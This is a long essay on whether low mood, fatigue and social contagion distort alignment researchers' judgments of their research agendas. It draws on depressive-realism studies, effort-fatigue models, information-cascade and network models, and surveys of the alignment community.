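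The depressive realism effect is small, even in its original form. Moore and Fresco's 2012 meta-analysis combined 75 studies covering 7,305 people and found a difference of 0.07 standard deviations in favour of depressive realism. At that size, a randomly chosen depressed person would be less optimistic than a randomly chosen non-depressed person about 52% of the time. The difference was 0.15 in studies with no objective standard to compare judgments with, and 0.03 in studies that had one. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* reports that Moore and Fresco found both groups substantially overestimated their control, by 0.53 and 0.60 standard deviations.

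In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered version of the button task with 246 online workers and 134 students, and added a test of overconfidence. Depressive symptoms predicted neither a weaker illusion of control nor less overconfidence. In one of the two samples, people with more symptoms overestimated their control, according to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, which also carries Alloy's reply. She objected that Dev and colleagues had repeated only one of her four experiments, the one with the least robust findings, and had asked about the light throughout the task rather than at the end. Her best point was that their non-depressed participants had shown no illusion of control, so the depressed ones could not have been more realistic. But Alloy also called the popular claim that depressed people see the world more accurately "too broad and general".

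The largest review so far supports her on that. Yeung, Lam and Chan (2026), in *Depression and accuracy of judgment*, combined 151 samples totaling about 33,000 people and found that depressed mood was associated with slightly less accurate judgment (0.09 standard deviations). Realism was more likely when people judged their own control or performance and when the task needed complex analysis. Distortion was more likely in severe clinical depression, on simple tasks, on questions that weren't about the person judging, and where social information was ambiguous.

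Taken at face value, this is mildly good news for a researcher who is a little low and thinks her own agenda is failing, because her question is complex and about herself. It is worse news for one who has concluded that the whole field is on the wrong track, or that her colleagues secretly agree with her. But Yeung and colleagues also found distortion more often in studies that did not mention depressive realism, which suggests that the experimenters' expectations may have influenced the results. Lingnan University, where Lam works, announced the review as showing that a depressive mood "may encourage sound judgment", although the review's overall result weakly points the other way. The university also warned that severe depression brings poor sleep, fatigue and difficulty concentrating, and that accuracy then suffers.

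### Predictions compared with what happened

A button task takes minutes and tests judgments about the present, but a judgment of futility is partly a forecast. In *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events*, Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis (2006) asked 153 people with varying levels of depressive symptoms how likely each of 40 events was to happen to them in the next 30 days. A month later, the participants reported which events had happened. People with many symptoms had been too pessimistic. Those with mild symptoms showed no consistent bias, and those with few symptoms leaned towards optimism, though not by a statistically significant amount.

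*Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes how a team that included Strunk repeated the exercise over three monthly surveys. The team recruited 372 adults with either very high or very low depressive symptoms and asked about 20 good events, such as a leisure trip, and 20 bad ones, such as a headache. The high-symptom group experienced fewer good events, so their pessimism was partly accurate. But they predicted even fewer than they experienced, while the low-symptom group predicted too many. Participants reported their own outcomes, which could have affected the result. But if depressed people forget good events, correcting for this would make their forecasts look more pessimistic.

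Depression can also make forecasts noisier without pushing them in one direction. In both studies, people with more symptoms predicted bad events less accurately, counting errors in either direction. *Moderately more than you wanted to know* describes a similar result from the 2010 football World Cup, where depressed forecasters did worse mainly because they paid too little attention to how often each kind of outcome usually happens. A researcher who assumes her low mood has made her too pessimistic may therefore be wrong to raise her estimate. If her mood has only made the estimate noisier, she has reason to give it less weight, but not to raise it.

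The bias seems to depend more on being currently depressed than on the person. *Hope and expectancies for future events in depression* (Thimm, Holte et al., 2013) compared 61 clinically depressed people with 42 who had previously been depressed and 46 who never had. The currently depressed people rated good events as less likely and bad events as more likely. Those who had recovered gave about the same probabilities as people who had never been depressed, although they still reported less hope. Because the groups were made up of different people, the study can't show that anyone's estimates changed on recovery, but it gives a gloomy researcher some reason to judge her agenda again after a rest.

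Justified pessimism differs from demoralization in that it responds to evidence. The findings above don't settle whether a depressed person's beliefs do. *Belief Updating Deficits in Depression*, a meta-analysis of 33 papers covering 3,431 people, examined how much people change their minds after good or bad news. Those with more depressive symptoms changed their minds slightly less after good news and no differently after bad news. The correlation for good news was −0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. So depressed people respond to evidence almost as much as anyone else.

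It isn't clear that depressed people are the ones in error. Healthy people tend to revise their risk of bad events more after good news than after bad. In the replication study *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, depressed participants revised about equally in both directions, which looks like the fairer way to treat evidence. In the monthly surveys, people with high symptom levels readily raised their expectations after a good event but had often lowered them again by the third month, whereas their gloomier revisions after bad events tended to last. If the same happens with research results, an agenda's good results would influence a depressed researcher's opinion less than its bad ones, even if she responded properly to each when it arrived. She might notice this if her estimate returned to its level before a successful experiment, although nothing had gone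 wrong since.

### Mood as information

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed one way mood might affect judgments. When someone asks how satisfied you are with your life, you can't review all of it, so you may check how you feel and treat the feeling as an answer. Whether a research agenda is worth continuing is about as large a question, and in a field with slow feedback, a researcher has little besides that feeling to consult at short notice.

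In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), Schwarz and Clore had 61 undergraduates describe a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail, then asked about their happiness and satisfaction with life. They also interviewed 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People in a good mood reported better lives, but bad weather stopped affecting the answers once the interviewer had drawn attention to it. Schwarz and Clore argued that people use a mood as information only while they think it is about the thing they are judging. A researcher who realizes that she slept four hours last night should therefore be able to discount much of her despair about alignment.

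The original evidence for this theory has not held up well. *The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being* calls the 1983 experiments a well-known demonstration but adds that later research has generally found only minor effects. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine experiments, most of them larger than the originals, and found that induced moods had small and inconsistent effects on how people rated their lives. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless had earlier looked for effects of the weather in survey answers from over a million Americans and found hardly any.

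These failures count against the idea that a bad afternoon can turn a researcher against her agenda. Mood should have the most influence on vague questions with no agreed standard, such as life satisfaction, yet it had little. The failures are weaker evidence about demoralization, which lasts for months. Experimenters can't induce that state in an hour, and it would be unethical to try for longer. Someone who has felt hopeless for months has had time to collect reasons that fit the feeling, and those reasons will remain after she has identified its source.

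### Fatigue and the price of effort

Exhaustion could make work seem pointless without changing any belief about its results. Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, had 36 people make 216 choices between resting for five seconds, which earned one credit, and squeezing a grip sensor, which earned six, eight or ten. The squeezes required 30% to 48% of a person's maximum strength. In a preliminary round, where people had to carry out only a tenth of their choices, they accepted these offers at least 95% of the time. In the main task, they had to carry out every choice, and they gradually started turning down offers they had valued before.

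They hadn't become unable to do the work, since they succeeded on about 97% of the squeezes they attempted. The rewards hadn't changed either. As effort accumulated, people became more reluctant to accept the harder squeezes, while the size of the reward mattered about as much as before. A simplified version of the model that Müller and colleagues fitted to the choices is

value of working = reward − k × F × effort²

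where k is a person's ordinary dislike of effort and F is their current fatigue. To take invented numbers, suppose an offer pays six credits for an effort of 4. If k × F is 0.2, the offer is worth 2.8, which beats the one credit for resting. If fatigue raises k × F to 0.35, the same offer is worth 0.4 and the person rests. An easy offer of ten credits for an effort of 2 is still worth 8.6, so even a tired person takes it.

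The model fitted best when it included two kinds of fatigue. One rose with each squeeze and fell with rest, while the other built up throughout the session regardless of rest. A weekend off might likewise leave a researcher fresher but still exhausted by the year, though squeezing a grip sensor is very different from a research career. Even for gripping, most studies infer fatigue from choices or performance and seldom ask people how tired they feel, as Müller, Milton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions*.

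Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the effects of physical fatigue on effort-based choice*, asked people to choose between uncertain amounts of future effort, before and after tiring exertion. Participants treated future effort as more burdensome when they were tired. An exhausted researcher deciding whether to spend another three years on her agenda may do the same, judging the work as if she would be this tired for all three years.

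Burnout, the longer-lasting state of exhaustion and cynicism, also seems to affect thinking. A 2022 meta-analysis by Hanna Malmberg Gavelin and colleagues found that patients with clinical burnout did somewhat worse than healthy people on tests of memory, attention and executive function, which includes planning and switching between tasks. Such deficits could make a researcher slower and more prone to error, which might cause her experiments to fail. But these tests don't measure whether burnout makes people's forecasts too pessimistic.

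### Three meanings of "it isn't worth it"

A researcher who says her agenda isn't worth it may have lowered her estimate of its chance of success, or the work may feel harder to her than it did, or she may no longer expect to enjoy a good result. Only the first is a belief about the work, but all three can lead her to quit, and they may feel alike to her.

The stopping rule from the formal models shows how exhaustion can make a researcher want to quit even if her opinion of the agenda hasn't changed. In the earlier example of an agenda that would produce a breakthrough every five years, the threshold for stopping was 25%. If exhaustion makes a year's work feel like twice as much effort, the threshold rises to 50%. A researcher who still gives the agenda a 40% chance now wants to leave, and she may then look for a flaw in the agenda to explain why.

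The extra strain a researcher feels when she is exhausted or low is real. If the work will exhaust her for as long as she does it, that may be a good reason to leave, and she doesn't need to prove first that the research agenda won't work. If a month's holiday would relieve the strain, she has good reason to take one.

Participants in the grip experiment turned down offers even though they could see that the offers were as good as ever. If exhaustion has the same effect in research, tired people will feel that the work isn't worth it whether or not their agenda is viable, so the feeling will be weak evidence about the agenda, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. But this is an inference from how people weigh effort against reward. Since the rewards were on the screen and success was nearly certain, the experiment couldn't show whether tired people also underestimate their chances.

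Pleasure is harder to separate from belief, because people with depression often expect less from an activity and then enjoy it less. *Reduced adaptation of glutamatergic stress response is associated with pessimistic expectations* reports both effects in a small comparison of people with major depression and healthy controls. The depressed participants predicted an activity's outcome accurately 38% of the time, underestimated it 38% of the time and overestimated it 24% of the time. The figures for the controls were 53%, 28% and 19%. So the depressed participants' low expectations were partly correct and partly too low. A depressed researcher may be right that solving her problem wouldn't make her happy, but the solution would be just as useful to everyone else.

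Hardly any of these studies involve experts judging their own long projects. The participants were mostly students, patients or people recruited online, and they judged lights, headaches and five-second squeezes. An expert has much more evidence, which might protect her judgment from her mood, but she also has more at stake and waits years to learn whether she was right, which might make her more vulnerable to it. These studies don't show how a demoralized researcher should correct a 10% estimate. The forecasting studies make it unlikely that severe depression gives her special insight, but the average effects are small, so it would also be unreasonable for colleagues to dismiss her arguments because she is depressed.

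### Advice for people who think the world is in danger

Nate Soares of MIRI argues that mood shouldn't follow the state of the world. He imagines that everyone has an internal "grim-o-meter", which many people try to keep in line with how bad things are. He thinks they learned this from films, in which a detective looking for a kidnapped child grows grimmer as the danger increases and relaxes only once the child is safe. He objects that the gauge has only seven settings, or perhaps twelve, while the world has billions of people in it, so anyone who set it by the state of the world would leave it at maximum for life. Soares would instead become grimmer when the task at hand gets hard and lighter whenever there is a chance to rest.

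This advice would also remove a source of confusion, because a researcher whose mood no longer depends on humanity's prospects has no reason to treat it as evidence about them. If Salamon is right that burnout carries some information about whether work was well chosen, the advice would lose some of that information. Soares's version keeps most of it, because the researcher's mood still responds to her current work.

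The usual complaint is that people can't separate their mood from how bad they think things are. One reader who accepted the argument for doing so asked the community for help because he couldn't do it at will. Some replies recommended habits of attention, or checking for a hidden belief that feeling bad about a problem helps to solve it. Others told him to start working on the problem, but that advice helps little if someone is already working on it and has come to think the work is futile.

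Another objection, a moral one, is that fear in proportion to the danger is the correct response. In her interview with Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers tackling large global problems, Rodriguez said she felt drawn to this view. Greenberg answered with a thought experiment from the psychiatrist David Burns, in which a dial controls how much of an emotion a person feels. Rodriguez said she would set her fear far lower than it was, though not at zero. Her answer suggests that she had been defending her fear as accurate partly because she believed it kept her working.

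In cognitive behavioural therapy, the usual treatment for anxious thoughts, a patient who worries that a friend no longer likes her might list the evidence for and against, and often feels better because the worry turns out to be exaggerated. Greenberg thinks this exercise doesn't suit people who work on existential risks, because they have usually spent years on the evidence already. When a therapist or a sceptical friend asks them to consider it, they reply that they have, and that it really is bad. Lam, in Lingnan University's announcement, similarly advises offering empathy to someone in distress before telling them to think rationally, since their perceptions may be correct.

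Allen Miller, a psychologist at the Beck Institute, holds the more conventional view. Jordan News quotes him as saying that therapists would do a client a disservice by accepting the client's account as reality instead of gently helping them examine it. Greenberg and Miller can both be right if they are talking about different beliefs. A researcher may have read extensively about whether advanced AI could kill everyone but never asked what evidence there is that her own work contributes nothing. She may also have weighed the evidence on her research agenda only once, when she was at her lowest.

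For hopelessness, Greenberg recommends behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which people go back to activities they have given up. They rate how much they expect to enjoy each activity, do it, and then rate how much they enjoyed it. Usually they enjoy it more than they predicted, and this can lift their mood even if they still think nothing matters. But the ratings give people quick feedback only on their pessimism about enjoyment. Alice, who correctly saw that she was making no progress on her problem, might have felt much better after a few weeks of this and still been right to leave.

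## How pessimism spreads between researchers

Colleagues can change a researcher's estimate of her agenda's chances as well as her mood. If a colleague quits and shows her the failed experiments that persuaded him, she learns something about the agenda and should lower her estimate. If she knows only that he quit, she can infer that he probably had reasons, though he may have been following somebody else. If she merely becomes gloomy from being around him, she has learned nothing about the agenda but may lower her estimate anyway. In each case, an outsider would see only that a second researcher had become pessimistic.

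### Copying a decision

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices, so later choices add no new evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even if everyone reasons correctly.

To apply their model to research, suppose people decide one after another whether to join an agenda that is in fact viable. Each starts by thinking the agenda is equally likely to be viable or not, and forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

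1. The first researcher has only her own impression to go on. There is a 30% chance that it is unfavourable, in which case she stays away.
2. The second can infer her impression from her choice. If his own is also unfavourable, he stays away too. If it is favourable, the two cancel out and he may as well toss a coin.
3. If both have stayed away, the third stays away even if her own impression is favourable, because it can't outweigh the other two choices.
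4. The fourth knows that the third would have stayed away regardless, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the position she was in and does the same, as does everyone after him.

A run in which everybody joins can start the same way. With these numbers, there is a 79% chance that a run of either kind has begun after two people, and a 25% chance that the group ends up rejecting the viable agenda. If 21 researchers each voted on their own impression, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

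Someone who sees twenty researchers in a row avoid an agenda should therefore learn very little from the last eighteen. A run like this is about three times as likely if the agenda is dead as if it is viable, so it lowers a 50% estimate that the agenda is viable to 25%. A single independent impression has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, so if all twenty had acted on their own impressions, the ratio for the run would be more than 20 million.

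Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a paper that goes from journal to journal. Each new referee hears about the earlier rejections and leans towards rejecting it too. Only rejections can accumulate, because one acceptance ends the process. The same may happen to a grant proposal that goes from funder to funder.

A cascade rests on so little information that a small amount of new public information can reverse it. In the version of the model where people can see each other's impressions, and not only their choices, a long enough run of favourable impressions will bring people back. A researcher who leaves an agenda therefore helps her successors by publishing her reasons for leaving and any remaining reasons to pursue it. If she leaves silently, they see only her choice.

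*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the theory with two urns. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one *a* and two *b*. Each participant privately saw one draw from the urn in use, then publicly guessed which urn it was, and was paid for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made it rational for later participants to ignore their own draws.

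*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) describes later experiments in which people departed from the theory in both directions. Some follow their own evidence when they ought to copy, which helps everyone who chooses after them. But people also fail to notice that guesses late in a run carry no information, and they don't always break a cascade when their private evidence is strong enough to justify it. The theory depends on nobody having very strong evidence. If some people may receive evidence that outweighs any number of earlier choices, a large enough group eventually gets the answer right. Alignment researchers seldom have evidence that strong, so this exception may not help them much.

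### When a whole community sees the same bad results

Sharing evidence prevents this kind of cascade, but in 2007 Kevin Zollman found another way for a group to go wrong. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes his computer model and tests how far its results hold. Simulated scientists choose between an established method that works 50% of the time and a new one. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but for all they know it works 49.9% of the time. In each round, every scientist runs 1,000 trials of the method she thinks is better, then uses her own results and her neighbours' to update her belief by Bayes' rule.

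In Zollman's model, scientists choose between an old method and a new one, and they learn nothing about the new one by using the old one. If a run of bad luck turns everybody against the new method, nobody is left to collect the data that would correct the mistake. This is more likely when every scientist sees every result. In a ring, where each scientist sees only two neighbours' results, a misleading batch discourages a few people while the rest carry on. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but more often settled on the better method. He gives the example of the theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, which lost most of its support after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the theory in the 1980s, and it proved to be right.

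Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. With ten scientists, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points once the new method worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better method and the fully connected group did so 99.1% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. The ring's advantage is large only if there are few scientists, they gather little data at a time, and the options are hard to tell apart.

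Many alignment agendas seem to meet those conditions, since each has perhaps a dozen people and few informative experiments a year. That makes Zollman's worry more relevant to them than to most of science, although Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone can confidently match real communities to such simple models. Learning a hundred times more slowly would also be a serious problem for a field that may have only a few years. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* notes more generally that whatever keeps scientists on different paths can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

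Other remedies don't require isolation, so everyone can still see all the results. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend that a community keep some stubborn or exploratory members who go on testing the less popular option, or that it require a minimum amount of data before giving up on one. A researcher who is one of the last people testing an agenda therefore has a reason to stay on it even if she thinks it probably won't work, because her results may save others from abandoning it wrongly. As Zollman notes, though, she bears the burden of exploring while the whole group benefits, so a community that relies on volunteers will probably have too few people exploring.

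People may also go along with their colleagues without being persuaded. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2023) simulates scientists who, other things being equal, prefer to act as their neighbours do. This preference generally makes it harder for a community to reach an accurate consensus. It also means that a researcher can't safely infer colleagues' beliefs from their behaviour, since half the people who stop working on an unfashionable agenda might still privately think it promising.

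### How much twenty pessimists count for

Statisticians have a simple way to discount opinions that aren't independent. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity with errors of the same typical size, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. The formula comes from comparing variances. Averaging m independent estimates divides the variance of one estimate by m, while averaging n correlated ones only multiplies it by (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

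| People | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Twenty pessimists whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide about as much evidence as two independent ones, and another eighty would add very little. Five people who reached their views by different routes can provide more evidence than a hundred who reached theirs the same way. If each pessimist's opinion alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 against an agenda, and all twenty agree, a researcher who starts with 50% confidence in the agenda should fall to roughly 32%. If she treated their opinions as independent, she would fall to 0.03%.

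It is hard to estimate ρ, the correlation between researchers' errors. Twenty people may agree because the evidence is clear, so their agreement alone doesn't show that their errors are correlated. Measuring the correlation would require a long list of past questions with known answers, which alignment doesn't have. A researcher can at least ask how her colleagues came to their views, and whether they trained under the same mentor or read the same few essays. She should be especially wary of the influence of anyone they all listen to. In experiments that Zollman reviews, group estimates drifted towards the first guesses of the best-connected members, whose opinions reached people repeatedly through different acquaintances.

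In the discussion under *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a 2022 forum post, one reader cited surveys in which machine-learning researchers took the risk of extinction seriously. Another asked how many of those researchers had got their concern from the community whose judgment was in question. A third accepted this point but added that people's beliefs also affect which field they join, since those who think the risk is small are more willing to build AI and those who think it is large are more likely to work on safety. A poll of either group therefore partly reflects who chose to join it.

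### Catching exhaustion, and leaving together

Burnout seems to cluster among colleagues. In 2000, Arnold Bakker and Wilmar Schaufeli studied 154 Dutch secondary-school teachers and found that those who saw more burnout around them were more burned out themselves. The link was strongest in teachers who were sensitive to other people's emotions and often talked with colleagues about problems at work. But the teachers reported on both themselves and their colleagues, so exhausted teachers may have overestimated their colleagues' burnout. In 2005, Bakker, Schaufeli and Pascale Le Blanc reported a similar link among 1,849 nurses in 80 European intensive care units, after adjusting for workload, autonomy and demanding patients. Bakker and others have found the same pattern for enthusiasm in teams of Dutch constabulary officers, so we can equally suspect that members of a hopeful team caught their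 mood from each other.

Will Felps and colleagues studied quitting in 45 branches of a bank and 1,038 departments of a hospitality company (*Turnover Contagion*, 2009). People were more likely to quit if their co-workers had been looking for other jobs or had few ties to their current ones, even after allowing for other differences between people and between groups.

Neither line of research can easily show that one person influenced another. A bad manager can exhaust a whole team, and everyone at a bank branch may start job-hunting after hearing it will close. Similar people also tend to join the same teams. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem, meaning that an observer can't work out how much members of a group influence each other just from seeing that they are alike. Researchers can adjust for shared conditions such as workload, but only for the ones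 they measured.

Experiments can isolate influence by randomly changing what people are exposed to. The largest, a 2014 study of about 690,000 Facebook users by Adam Kramer and colleagues, hid some of the positive posts in some users' feeds. Those users then wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand. This is evidence of influence, but the effect is tiny, and users may have been matching the tone of their feeds without feeling any worse. A despairing colleague could have a much larger effect than a Facebook feed, but researchers can't randomly assign people to work beside one for a year.

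Departures can also give the remaining researchers a good reason to leave. If losing a collaborator cuts a researcher's expected rate of breakthroughs from 0.2 a year to 0.1, the stopping threshold in the earlier example doubles from 25% to 50%. She could then be right to leave even if she thinks the agenda is as viable as before.

### MIRI's pessimism and the agendas near it

Some alignment researchers believe pessimism has spread through their field in this way. One, whom MIRI had once supported, made the case in a comment on Wentworth's 2024 post about researchers choosing easy problems. MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for any system to have beliefs and goals and to act on them. The commenter argued that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed.

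Learning from MIRI's failure is reasonable up to a point. If MIRI had a 70% chance of failing even if agent foundations is viable, and was certain to fail if it isn't, then someone who gave the agenda a 50% chance of being viable should lower that to 41% after the failure. The commenter blamed much of the failure on MIRI itself, citing poor organization, a tendency to listen mainly to its own members and too little attention to earlier research. The more those faults explain the failure, the weaker it is as evidence about anyone else's work. One reader of MIRI's strategy update similarly argued that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. If the errors in 15 such attempts have a correlation of 0.5, the attempts provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

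The commenter described a second, different effect. People who hear that humanity is almost certainly lost may decide they might as well assume MIRI is wrong, much as Rodriguez acts as if effort makes a difference. This becomes a mistake if they also stop reading MIRI's arguments, because some of them concern specific technical obstacles that would be worth knowing about even if the overall forecast is too pessimistic.

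It is unclear how much of the decline in enthusiasm MIRI caused. The comment doesn't count the people who left agent foundations or never started. Language models arrived during the same years and offered newcomers experiments with quick results, and another reader of Wentworth's post thought the theoretical work suffered mainly from a lack of quick feedback. Both would have reduced interest in agent foundations even if MIRI had stayed hopeful. MIRI also published its reasons, so some of those who lost hope may have found them convincing, which would be learning rather than contagion. The claim of contagion would be more persuasive if researchers who knew MIRI's staff personally had lost hope sooner than equally well-informed researchers who didn't.

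### Being told that you aren't good enough

*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* is about a more personal kind of pessimism. Its author was dropping out of Stanford to work on alignment when another post suggested that people should estimate how good they are at research and do something else if they fall below some level. The author replied that people can improve a great deal, that nobody can judge a researcher's potential after one year, and that constant hints to the contrary probably contribute to burnout. A reader objected that the post gave little evidence for this, and the author agreed the criticism was fair.

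The replies included evidence on both sides. One person said that in 2015, after they had studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months, a senior member of the community told them they were probably not smart enough for alignment. They stayed because other senior people were encouraging, and two years later the person who had discouraged them admitted to having been wrong. Another person had tried alignment research, suffered for it, and left for a relaxed and well-paid job in machine learning. They wished somebody had told them earlier, and bluntly, to give up, and they wanted the community to keep saying it.

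Neither story shows how often such verdicts are right, because people driven away by a harsh remark in 2015 were unlikely to be reading the forum in 2022, whether or not the remark was accurate. A newcomer can still judge how much evidence the speaker had. A mentor who has supervised her for a year can support a verdict by pointing to particular weaknesses, whereas someone who met her at a workshop has almost no evidence to offer.

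One reader defended strict selection, pointing out that medicine and the military weed people out too. Another added that strict selection makes sense if a few exceptional people produce most of the value, say a thousand times as much as a good colleague, but much less sense if they produce three times as much. Even if a few people do produce most of the value, the community needs a way to recognize them, and one experienced reader admitted to having overestimated some people's ability and underestimated others'. That reader recommended short trials of real work, because the best predictor of whether people can do something is whether they do it when they try.

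One commenter described how two beliefs can trap a person. She believes the world will end unless somebody acts, so any other use of her time feels like a betrayal, but she also believes she isn't good enough to help. Together these beliefs leave her unable to stop or feel hopeful, and she may have picked up both from the people around her without examining either.

### A widely read resignation

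In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew far more attention than any of these forum posts. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data before developers train it to behave as they want. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his statement, in which he accuses both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

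Coxon, who was not an alignment researcher, objected to doing alignment research in a rush, but did not say that it is futile. He called himself optimistic about coordination between AI developers, though he thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. An alignment researcher who read his statement and felt that her own work was pointless must have drawn that conclusion herself.

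Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that Coxon's resignation drew attention mostly because the audience was ready for it. Earlier resignations over safety had made little impression, but by September a striking mathematical result from OpenAI and an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face had made people outside the industry take notice. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*, and a prominent critic of the AI companies appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects advocacy groups knew in advance and helped spread the statement, but he thinks nobody, including Coxon, expected it to travel so far.

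Wide attention doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Lambert writes that a substantial group of employees at the leading companies already held views like Coxon's, and Coxon says that colleagues who sound measured in the press express fear in private. If so, some of the agreement that followed came from people who now felt able to say what they had long believed. An estimate that the risk of extinction is more than 10% also circulated that week. Lambert traces it to a post by Hubinger, who in early 2024 had already given similar odds for several routes to catastrophe. To show that pessimism spread, someone would have to ask the same researchers for their estimates before and after the event.

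The resignation is also weak evidence that Coxon's fears are correct. Companies with thousands of employees will include some who are very worried, whether or not the worry is justified, and the most worried are the most likely to resign publicly. His claims about what his colleagues say in private are more useful, because he was in a position to hear those conversations and others can confirm or deny his account.

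### What a community rewards

Some communities reward people for giving up. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations* raises the concern that effective altruists have become too fond of announcements that a project is closing. A post about the end of the Center for Effective Aid Policy received 538 points on their forum, although relationships in that field can take years to produce results. A commenter disagreed, drawing on the record of AIM, a charity incubator. The commenter argued that out of six new charities, closing the weakest two after two years and moving their staff and money to the strongest two would do far more good, yet only about half that many close. Praise for quitting may therefore be correcting a bias towards carrying on. The original poster replied that funders and founders can reasonably disagree, since a funder can easily move money to a better project,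 while a founder who joins one may only displace another good applicant.

Leading AI companies put pressure on their staff in the other direction. An employee who decides that alignment can't succeed in time may have to give up a salary, shares and most of her friends. In *What just happened?*, Ngo says that people who work on alignment, himself included, were extremely afraid of criticizing powerful people in public. He found that he had strongly downvoted an old post about the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He also describes optimism spreading by something like a cascade. Paul Christiano's forecasts about AI had been good, so people took his presence at OpenAI as a point in favour of the company's whole strategy. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there, and readers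 couldn't tell whether he had no criticisms or was keeping them to himself.

Lambert thinks that life inside OpenAI and Anthropic distorts people's judgment of technical progress, and he describes a "religious energy" among their staff, especially at Anthropic. He adds that many of them bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right, which makes them too sure of their next forecast. Someone who overestimates how fast AI will improve may also overestimate the danger, so this pressure can produce pessimism about alignment as well as optimism. Lambert's evidence is largely agreement among his friends outside the two companies, whose errors may be as correlated as those of the people inside.

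Incentives make some opinions more informative than others. Suppose that 90% of a company's alignment researchers would call their work promising if it were, that 70% would still do so if it weren't, and that the rest would call it hopeless. A researcher there who calls the work promising then provides a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in its favour, while one who calls it hopeless provides a ratio of 3 against it. At an organization known for its pessimism, where hopeful researchers have to keep defending their view to colleagues, the numbers would be reversed, and a researcher who said that an agenda was working should be given more weight than one who called it hopeless.

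## What surveys and individual cases show about alignment researchers

A researcher can adjust for her colleagues' incentives only if she knows what they believe. Alignment researchers have sometimes overestimated how gloomy their colleagues were.

### What researchers think, and what they think their colleagues think

In 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company with its own alignment agenda, polled about 125 alignment researchers. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents rated their agreement with statements about the field, then guessed how the community as a whole would rate the same statements. They generally doubted that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They also doubted that existing agendas covered the plausible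 approaches well.

Respondents were good at predicting which kinds of research their colleagues favoured, but not how they saw the future. Most did not expect AGI within five years, yet they thought the community did. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected the community to be. Expecting significant progress is consistent with doubting that it will be enough, so most of these researchers seem to have been pessimistic about the outcome without thinking the work futile. A newcomer who adopted the mood she perceived would have become more pessimistic than her colleagues actually were.

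Some of the differences in opinion were related to temperament. Alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotion. People who led alignment organizations were much more optimistic by nature than the other respondents, which fits the earlier guess that more hopeful people are more likely to stay in a field with slow feedback. Scores on the personality and values questionnaires also predicted respondents' opinions about alignment better than chance, so researchers who have read the same papers may disagree partly because of their personalities or values. But AE Studio ran many exploratory comparisons, and "better than chance" can describe a weak relationship.

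The respondents were volunteers who mostly found the survey through posts on two forums, and AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. One reader had abandoned the survey because it was too long, and suspected that those who finished it were mostly junior people with time to spare. The company replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also listed their employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, though an employer needed only one respondent to be listed. AE Studio also has an interest in the results, since it pursues neglected approaches and took the field's doubts as a reason to fund more of them. But it published the anonymized data, so others can check its interpretation.

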